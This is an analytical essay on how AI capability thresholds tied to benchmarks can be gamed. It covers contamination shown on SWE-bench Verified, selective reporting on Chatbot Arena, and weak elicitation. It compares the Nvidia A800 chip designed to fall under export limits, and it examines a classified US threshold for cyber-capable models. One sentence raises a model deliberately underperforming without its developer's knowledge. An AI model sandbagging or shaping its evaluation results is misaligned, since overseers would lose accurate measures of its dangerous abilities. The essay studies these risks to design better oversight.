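The rule is much harder to defend if crossing the threshold permanently bars the company from releasing the model, because a wrong value could then keep a harmless model off the market. In that case, the owner should be able to ask an outside panel for an exception. The panel would check the whole benchmark and decide on the correction without knowing the new model's result. The owner would then publish the old and new values and the model's score under both.

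A developer that lowers its own threshold after seeing a result is only being more cautious. But a government could lower its threshold to catch a company it disliked, so it should neither raise nor lower the threshold until it has decided what to do with the model.

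## How a public threshold is gamed and what limits the gaming

Even if a threshold's owner promises not to change it after seeing a result, the developer can still try to influence the score. Developers want the highest score they can get on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models, but they want to stay below a threshold if crossing it means a review or a delay.

Contamination raises scores, so at a threshold it tends to cause false alarms. Weak elicitation lowers scores, and a developer hoping to avoid a review lacks the strong incentive to elicit well that competing for first place provides. As a result, a dangerous model may score below the threshold and go unreviewed.

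Contamination can also hide danger if it inflates the score used to set the threshold. Suppose model M scored 25% because it had seen some of the answers, but could have solved only 17.5% of the tasks unaided. A new model with the same ability that had not seen the answers would score about 17.5%, well below a threshold set at M's 25%.

### Evidence of inflated scores

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

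OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

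GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's ID.

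This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks alone would be worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. The owner of a threshold on this benchmark would have been relying on scores that were too low because of faulty tests and too high because of remembered answers, with no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

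The owner would also have lost the threshold when OpenAI dropped the benchmark. OpenAI had good reasons, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" too. But a developer whose next model was about to cross a threshold could look for faults as an excuse to abandon the test. A policy should therefore name a replacement benchmark in advance, or keep the old threshold in force until a new one is ready.

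Developers can inflate a score without contamination by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers to their request. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

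Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

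These two pairs are too few to show how large the effect usually is. The paper's simulations don't establish its size either, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

A developer trying to stay below a threshold could test several versions of a model and publish the lowest score. On a hypothetical 200-task test with a 17.5% threshold, a model with a true success rate of 20% scores below the threshold about one time in six. If the developer tested five equally capable versions and the results were independent, at least one would score below the threshold about 60% of the time. In practice the chance would be lower, because the versions would tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks.

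### Ways to stay below the line

The simplest way to get a low score is to limit how much the model reasons during the test. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the same harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. A developer subject to a 50% threshold could choose a low reasoning setting, report the score truthfully and avoid a review.

A developer could also test an early version of its model. Models can improve a lot in the last weeks of training, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview was much weaker at hacking than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Thorough testing takes time, so some gap between test and release is hard to avoid, but the owner can require a shorter retest of the final version. Leaderboards have a similar problem, and Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena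 is the one its developer sells.

A developer can also game the threshold by training away only the skill that the benchmark measures. If it made its model worse at attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, the only target in ExploitBench, but left its ability to attack the Linux kernel alone, the score would fall much more than the danger. Singh and colleagues showed that training can raise a score in a similarly narrow way. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. So training can change one score a lot without changing much else, though the experiment doesn't show that lowering a score this way is as easy as raising it.

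A model might also deliberately underperform without its developer's knowledge.

Finally, a developer can design its product to fall just short of the limit, which requires no deception. The best-documented example is a computer chip.

### The Nvidia A800

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for AI. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that met two conditions:

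- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- It had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits would be just enough.

Officials didn't have to test the chips, because the rule used the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Kendler (2022), then the assistant secretary responsible for export controls, explained in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* that the government had kept the controls narrow to limit the effect on trade.

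A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by making a chip that didn't meet one of them. Nvidia's existing A100 chip had a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, with a rate of 400, according to The Express Tribune. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that Nvidia and other companies cut the transfer rates of their special chips for China without changing peak processing performance.

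Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600. Nvidia had a strong motive to keep selling to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* cites a report that the company could lose $400 million in a quarter without an exemption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia "legally developed chips below the control thresholds".

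A year later the government changed the rule. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some unrestricted chips could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits changed like this:

| Consequence | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | Transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s **and** processing score of at least 4,800 | Processing score of at least 4,800, **or** at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
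| Government notified before export to China | No such category | Processing score of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 |

Density is the processing score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. Limiting density stops a buyer from getting around the processing limit by using more, smaller chips. Three modern chips that each score 1,600 provide as much processing as one that scores 4,800, but under the old rule none of them would have needed a licence. CSET notes that lowering the limit to 1,600 instead would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, which the government didn't want to restrict.

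A designer could still get below the density limit by making the chip larger, but that would make it more expensive to produce. A chip with a processing score of 4,700 and an area of 700 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it needs a licence. To bring the density below 5.92, the designer would have to spread the same processing over about 800 square millimetres. Even then, the seller would have to notify the government, which would have 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

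Export Compliance Daily reports that officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and a newer related chip, the H800. Dropping the transfer-rate condition should have been enough to catch the A800, since its processing performance hadn't changed. By the time the government announced the new rule in October 2023, Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 for about a year.

The government's mistake was to include a condition that manufacturers could easily avoid meeting without making the chip much less useful for training AI. Similarly, a benchmark is a poor choice for a capability threshold if a developer can easily lower a model's score while keeping the dangerous ability, even if the threshold is set at a sensible number.

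### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Nvidia could design a chip with a transfer rate of 400, but an AI developer can't design a model to score 17.4% in the same way, because developers learn what a model can do by training and testing it. They can forecast scores and adjust a finished model, but they have much less control over the score than a chip designer has over the transfer rate. They have more control over the test conditions, so gaming an AI threshold is more likely to involve the testing than the design.

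A model that scores below a threshold at release can also become more capable later. The A800's limit was permanent, but users can give a model better tools or train it further. A model released at 17.4% might reach 25% within months, so designing a model to fall just below a limit is riskier than designing a chip that way.

The incentives also differ, because Nvidia could sell a slower chip in China and the full version elsewhere, while a developer that weakened its only flagship model to avoid a review would make it less attractive to every customer. The threshold would still serve its purpose if the developer removed just the dangerous ability, but not if it removed only what the benchmark measures and left the dangerous ability in place.

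Perhaps the biggest difference is that Nvidia didn't write the rule. Many AI companies set their own thresholds, run their own tests and decide what the results mean, so they can escape a restriction by changing the threshold instead of designing around it.

The A800 case is about hardware, and the studies of SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena are about scores that developers wanted to raise. None of them is evidence that a developer has kept a score down to avoid a safety threshold. That would be difficult to prove, because most companies describe their thresholds in words, often leaving no exact number to stay below, and because a deliberately weak test looks the same from outside as a rushed one. An outsider would need to get a much higher score from the same version of the model, then find records showing why the developer hadn't.

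If many developers reported scores against the same numeric threshold, researchers could look for clustering just below it. If the threshold were 17.5%, for example, ten models scoring between 15% and 17.4% and only one between 17.5% and 20% would be suspicious. But with only a few leading models a year, it could take years to collect enough results.

### What limits the gaming

Withholding test questions is the usual defence against contamination. Scale AI worked with the US government's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), to develop DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's head of policy, who argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed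 ones.

Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for a developer to train away only the measured skill, since the developer doesn't know exactly what the benchmark's owner will measure. But secrecy doesn't prevent weak elicitation, and outsiders can't find faults in questions they can't read, so the owner has to pay for more checking.

The test questions may not stay secret for long. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer running its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every request that users send to that model. A benchmark owner who tests a model over the internet also sends the questions to the developer. The owner can ask the developer not to keep them, or can run the model on its own computers if the developer will provide a copy.

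Writing new tasks for every round limits the damage from leaks, but it takes a lot of work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 existing tasks. More than 5,000 reviews produced 500 tasks, and about 82 of them still turned out to be faulty. The owner also has to rescore the reference model on every new set, and might need new sets often. Constantin quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

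An owner can also put several measures behind one headline number, but a developer can game an average by lowering one score. Suppose the headline number is the average of five hacking tests, the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 60% on each. If the developer trains the model down to 5% on one test, the average falls to 49% and the developer avoids review, even though the model is as dangerous as before in the other four areas. If a score of 55% on any one test also triggered review, the developer would have to weaken the model on all five. Similarly, the 2023 chip rule is harder to avoid because a chip can trigger the licence requirement in more than one way.

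More triggers mean more false alarms and a more complicated rule. One commenter told the government that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified the calculations. CSET calls even the updated rules "highly complex". The owner of an AI threshold could keep the public rule simple by publishing the headline number and a short list of individual scores that also trigger review.

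To limit selective reporting, Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every result permanently, including those for private versions, and to cap the number of versions a developer can test at once. They suggest a maximum of three. A threshold owner could require the same disclosure, but shouldn't use the highest score from a single run. On the 200-task test, a harmless model with a true rate of 15% would reach the 17.5% threshold at least once in five independent runs about 64% of the time. It's better to average repeated runs of the same version under the same conditions, then use the highest average among the versions and harnesses tested.

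Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a low score. But they need the final version of the model, enough computing power and some help from the developer, which knows best how to get good results from the model. Providing these can delay a release and expose trade secrets, and it gives the developer influence over the testers. Chatbot Arena's organisers were also outsiders, yet they let favoured developers test privately and withhold results. An outside tester's contract should therefore guarantee access and the right to publish conclusions, including those the developer dislikes.

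Penalties for weak elicitation would address the cause of missed dangers more directly, but they would have to be large. Cheating pays on average if the gain is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If avoiding a three-month delay is worth $50 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to remove the incentive. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that, though a company might also worry about its reputation.

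A fair penalty also needs a clear standard of effort, because someone may later discover a technique the developer couldn't have known about. The owner could require at least as much effort as the developer puts into the scores it advertises. If a company's launch announcement gives 25% on a benchmark and its safety report gives 15% for the same model, the 25% should count. This rule is easy to enforce and costs almost nothing, but it works only for benchmarks that companies use in their marketing.

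For other benchmarks, the owner could let outsiders challenge a model's low score for six months after its release. If someone got the same version to score above the threshold using tools that were available when the developer tested it, the developer would have to carry out the review it had skipped and restrict access in the meantime. The owner wouldn't need to prove that the developer had cheated, and a developer that tested properly would have little to fear. Such challenges would be far less useful for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

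## The classified threshold in the US executive order of June 2026

A developer can't aim just below a threshold if it doesn't know where the threshold is. The US government is keeping one such threshold secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells officials to test AI models' hacking abilities in a classified process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies can volunteer such a model for government review before they release it. By early December, the government had published neither the threshold nor the terms of the review.

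### What the order requires

The order gave officials 60 days to set up the classified tests and the voluntary review. The order, published in the Federal Register, put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which specialises in electronic spying) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

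The NSA's director makes the final decision, but the order doesn't make clear whether that decision is about the threshold value or about whether each model has crossed it. Officials must "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and the director must make "such a determination". The literal reading is that the director chooses the threshold value. A developer that disputed the decision couldn't use the order to challenge it in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

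The threshold is narrower than the name "covered frontier model" suggests, because the tests assess only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model could be dangerously good at biology and stay below the threshold if it was bad at hacking. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the approach also departs from earlier federal practice, which relied on computing-power thresholds.

Under the voluntary part, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

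The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to these partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If the partners were due to receive a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might wait until November. The partners' early access gives defenders a head start, but the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, and it doesn't require anyone to add safeguards to a covered model.

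The last part of the section rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't cite it to force a company to get approval. But the clause doesn't stop them from using other laws to restrict a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the president signed the order.

### From the signing to the secret framework

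Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, and said, "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft would have asked companies for up to 90 days of access. Industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

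On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials hadn't yet finished the voluntary framework, so neither restriction came from it.

They finished it by early August, after selected companies had seen a draft and sent back changes. On 4 August the White House presented the final version to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, the companies at the presentation couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work from memory.

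In early September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. This doesn't show that Astra is a covered frontier model, since developers can submit a model to find out whether it is one. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review, or even say that one took place.

On 9 September the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 26 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they accept that there may be good reasons to withhold some portions, but argue that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure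 and operational details.

The framework was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers. On 3 December, administration officials met AI companies to discuss a separate agreement, the White House Accord. The statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* set dates for the companies' internal controls and outside auditors but did not mention releasing the framework.

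### What the order classifies and what the White House withholds

The threshold and the framework differ in legal status, though press coverage often treats them as one secret. The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process.

| Information | Under the order | Public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, tasks and test conditions | Part of the classified process | Not released |
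| Threshold value | Officials set it through the classified process | Not released, and no reported leak of a number |
| Models' results | Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Not released |
| Terms of the voluntary review | Not classified | The document's title, date and length, plus a few leaked provisions |
| Names of trusted partners | Not classified | No government list |

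The threshold value is the least clearly classified of these, because the order doesn't separately state that it is secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats it as classified too, which is the natural reading, since the number comes from a classified process.

The White House made a different argument about the framework in August, when an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark defends a choice not to publish, and it suggests that the official didn't regard the framework as classified. But by the end of October the government was claiming in court that releasing it could damage national security. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless officials classified some or all of the document after August, or the official was referring to only some of the material.

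The leaks about the framework describe the threshold only in words. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. People briefed on the framework said there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". A later Axios story, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), adds that the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

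If the leaked definition is accurate, a model may cross the NSA's threshold and still not be covered. An open-weight model could be as good at hacking as a covered model but fall outside the definition. "State-of-the-art" could also be relative to other models, so a model could stop being covered as others improve, even though it is no less useful to an attacker. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether "state-of-the-art" is an extra condition or a loose description of the secret threshold.

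### What information requests have produced

Requests for information can still be useful despite classification. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses, and classification protects only the records, or parts of records, that officials have properly classified.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework in early August and called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed its own request on 7 August and sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September, according to Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of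 Science and Technology Policy.

Protect Democracy wanted information about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority for the review, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group asked the court to order disclosure of only the unclassified material by 30 September. The threshold value could therefore stay secret even if the group wins.

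The first response came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy within two weeks. It was 132 pages long, with nearly everything redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus got the pages from Protect Democracy and found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

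Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software weaknesses, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

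The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which reveals more than the 132 pages did. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- The record on legal authority is a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
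- The other 28 records are emails and one letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

The first of these emails was sent five weeks before the framework was finished and a day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, although the index doesn't name the model. Officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered before they finished the rules for covered models. But whoever compiled the index in October may have applied the label retrospectively.

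The government justified withholding the framework by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. It has a fairly strong case for withholding a draft order that contains legal advice, but its claim to protect internal deliberations seems weaker for a final document that officials had already shown to outside companies.

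The government also claims that it can't reasonably separate any part of the framework for release. It is hard to believe that this is true of all seven pages. The provision about open models, for instance, wouldn't help an attacker or a foreign government work out the threshold. A judge can read the withheld pages privately and decide whether any part can be released, though courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Bot Mutiny found no ruling by 6 November.

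This request has forced the government to identify the framework document and give legal reasons for withholding it, but requests haven't produced any of the framework's text, let alone the threshold. Congress may have more success, since its committees can examine classified material without making it public. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs as promising oversight of AI companies.

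### Developers who can't tell whether they are covered

A developer can't make the kind of forecast that METR's template requires, because it doesn't know the government's test or threshold value. Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the industry didn't know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who was on the list of trusted partners. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

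The coalition argues in its letter that the secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. If only the largest companies know the framework, they could gain influence over the rules and entrench the use of their own models. The companies invited to comment on the draft had a chance to shape it, and they know the procedure, which would help them plan a launch. But they may not know much more about the threshold itself, since people briefed on the framework couldn't say what "state-of-the-art" meant.

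A small developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. The order lets developers of any size engage with the government while a model is still under development. But the developer can't tell from a yes or no about one model how close its next one will be. It would also have to deal with several security agencies to get the answer, which is a much bigger burden for a company of 20 people than for OpenAI.

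Developers of open-weight models appear to be exempt for now, but Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open models. The leaked assurance also applies only after a model has been released, so it leaves open whether the government might ask to see one before then. A developer deciding today whether to publish next year's weights therefore can't rely on the exemption.

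The administration doesn't appear to have directly answered the complaint about smaller labs. The closest thing to a reply comes from unnamed people familiar with the August meeting, who told Mitchell the framework gives little guidance because it will change as the technology develops. That may explain why officials avoided a permanent definition, but they could publish a dated one and revise it.

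### Decisions that outsiders can't compare

Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats similar models alike, because its scores and decisions are both secret. If both were public, the government would have to explain any decision to cover GPT-5.6 Sol but exclude a rival's model that had scored higher on the same test.

The order also directs officials to "maintain" the benchmarking process, so they can presumably change the tests and the threshold as models improve. They don't have to announce a change, so the public couldn't tell whether an official had moved the threshold to help or hurt one company.

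*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, gives hypothetical examples of favouritism. The government could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened, but argues that the secrecy would hide it if one did.

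The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why a common measure would be useful. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic claimed other models on the market already had the hacking ability that prompted the export controls, and that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. With a public benchmark and threshold, anyone could have compared Fable 5's score with its competitors' scores. However, the government acted under export-control law before it had finished the framework, so the episode isn't evidence that it has applied the classified threshold inconsistently.

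The administration does not appear to have replied on consistency either. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because tests related to national security could contain classified information, TechRadar reports. That is a reason to protect the test questions and perhaps the threshold value, but a much weaker reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a developer can contest it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

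### Voluntary review or licensing

The most serious objection, made by critics on both the right and the left, is that companies may have no real choice about taking part. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, the think tank where Hammond works, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Lawyers writing on Mondaq suggested more cautiously that participation might prove close to mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

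The case rests mainly on what happened in June and July:

1. The Commerce Department's controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from public access.
2. Two weeks later, OpenAI replaced the open launch it had planned for GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. Altman called this "bad news" and said that it was at the government's request.
3. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

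By the end of this sequence, the government was in effect approving a release. It lifted the controls on Anthropic after the company agreed to several conditions, including coordinating with the government on future models. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which is a strong motive when the government has just taken a competitor's product off the market.

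Some of this evidence has another explanation. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. A government worried about one model can restrict it under existing law, with or without a review programme. OpenAI might also have wanted to cooperate, but it probably wouldn't have chosen the limited launch without pressure. RANE (2026) reports that the company said at the time that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

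The administration answers this in the order itself, which describes the framework as voluntary, rules out using Section 3 to create a licensing requirement, and sets no penalty for a company that declines. Supporters can add that Trump narrowed the draft after companies complained, which an administration bent on controlling releases would be unlikely to do. Fortune reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. Altman also described the Astra review in friendly terms, though a company that expects to need the government's approval again has good reason to sound friendly.

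Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory scheme through this order, because that would have required an existing or new statute. It adds that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without one. This makes formal licensing under the order unlikely. But informal pressure is harder to challenge, since a company that agrees to a request has no binding demand to contest in court.

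A better test of whether the review is voluntary would be to see if a company can refuse to submit a leading model and release it without retaliation. If a company has done this, the public may not know, because companies don't have to disclose whether they took part and the government won't say which models are covered.

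## Reasons to withhold a threshold value and the replies

Most of the good reasons to keep parts of a capability test secret apply to its items or detailed results, and few justify hiding the threshold value.

### What an adversary could learn

The White House defends its secrecy on national security grounds. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but gives a more specific version of the argument, which is that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the NSA's test covered 200 ways of breaking into a network, all of which the agency knew how to spot, a foreign intelligence service that read the list would look for a 201st. Some tasks might also rely on weaknesses that software makers haven't fixed yet.

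That is a strong reason to hide the items. It is also a reason to hide detailed results, since a list of the tasks a model solved would show an attacker what to use it for.

The risk of helping an adversary is a weak reason to hide the value. If the benchmark is secret, an adversary learns almost nothing from "30%", because 30% of an unknown set of tasks could be easy or very hard. If the benchmark is public, an adversary learns from "30% on ExploitGym" roughly how much hacking ability worries the government. But a spy agency can test models on ExploitGym for itself, and it would presumably use the best one it could get, whatever threshold the government had set.

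The value would be more sensitive if officials had derived it from gaps in the country's defences. For example, they might set the threshold at 30% because models that scored 30% had broken into a power company's network in a secret exercise. Even then, they could publish the number and keep the exercise secret.

Hickok replies that drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permitting all involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review. The comparison is imperfect because a crash-test procedure poses no security risk if published, but it's still a good argument for publishing the criteria. Hickok also points out that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

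The risk that benchmark tasks will leak into training data justifies hiding the tasks and their answers, but not the threshold. A developer that knows the threshold is a score of 30% still can't train its model on tasks it hasn't seen.

### Aiming just below the line

One argument for withholding the value is that publishing it makes gaming easier. A developer that knows the value can aim just below it, as Nvidia did with US export limits when it designed the A800 chip. If the value is secret, the developer has to guess how low to aim.

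Suppose a model scores 22%. If the developer knows that the threshold is 20%, it has to lower the score by just over two points to avoid a review. If it knows only that the threshold is 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, it has to get below 10% to be sure of avoiding one. Secrecy helps if the developer lowers the score by removing dangerous abilities, because it will remove more of them. But if the developer lowers the score by testing the model badly, secrecy gives it a reason to test even worse.

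Hiding the threshold value to prevent gaming helps most when someone other than the developer runs the test, as the US government does in its classified process. A company can't use this argument to justify hiding its own threshold, because the company is the one that might game it and already knows the value.

### When announcing the test works better

Secrecy about what a test covers can also backfire. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks whether teachers should tell students exactly what an exam will cover, and compares this to the police's decision whether to announce where they watch for speeding drivers.

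A simple example is a road with ten stretches, of which the police can watch two. A driver caught speeding pays $100. If the police keep their locations secret, a speeding driver has a 20% chance of being caught on any stretch, so the expected fine is $20 per stretch. If they announce their locations, drivers know they will be fined for speeding on those two stretches but not on the other eight.

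| What speeding on one stretch is worth to the driver | Stretches driven slowly if locations are secret | Stretches driven slowly if the police announce them |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 10 | 2 |
| $30 | 0 | 2 |
| $120 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, suppose the police watch *G* of *Z* stretches, the fine is *K*, and speeding on one stretch is worth *V* to the driver. Secrecy makes the driver slow down everywhere if

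*V* < (*G*/*Z*) × *K*.

If *V* is higher than that but lower than *K*, secrecy achieves nothing, but an announcement protects the *G* watched stretches. If *V* is higher than *K*, neither works.

Real drivers differ in how much they value speeding. If 30% of them value it at $15 and the rest at $30, secrecy produces an average of three slow stretches per driver and announcing produces two. Once fewer than 20% of drivers are in the $15 group, announcing is better. Lazear similarly concludes that students who find learning difficult should be told exactly what an exam requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students.

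Suppose a government can afford to test AI models for two of ten dangerous skills. If it finds that a developer hasn't safeguarded one, it imposes a delay that costs the developer $20 million. If the government keeps secret which two it will test, leaving a skill unguarded has an expected cost of $4 million. A developer will therefore safeguard all ten skills if each safeguard costs $3 million. If each costs $6 million, it will safeguard none, but it would have safeguarded two if the government had announced which two it would test.

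Some of Lazear's assumptions fit AI developers quite well. Governments can't test for everything, and companies weigh the cost of safeguards against the penalty for getting caught. But in a voluntary review with no formal penalty, *K* is close to zero unless the company fears some informal punishment, so neither keeping the threshold secret nor announcing it would have much effect.

Skills may not be separate in the way that stretches of road are. Training a model to refuse requests for one kind of attack may make it refuse others, so announcing two skills could protect more than two. But an attacker may need only one unguarded skill, so protecting two skills out of ten could be worth much less than a fifth of protecting all ten. That would make secrecy more attractive whenever it works.

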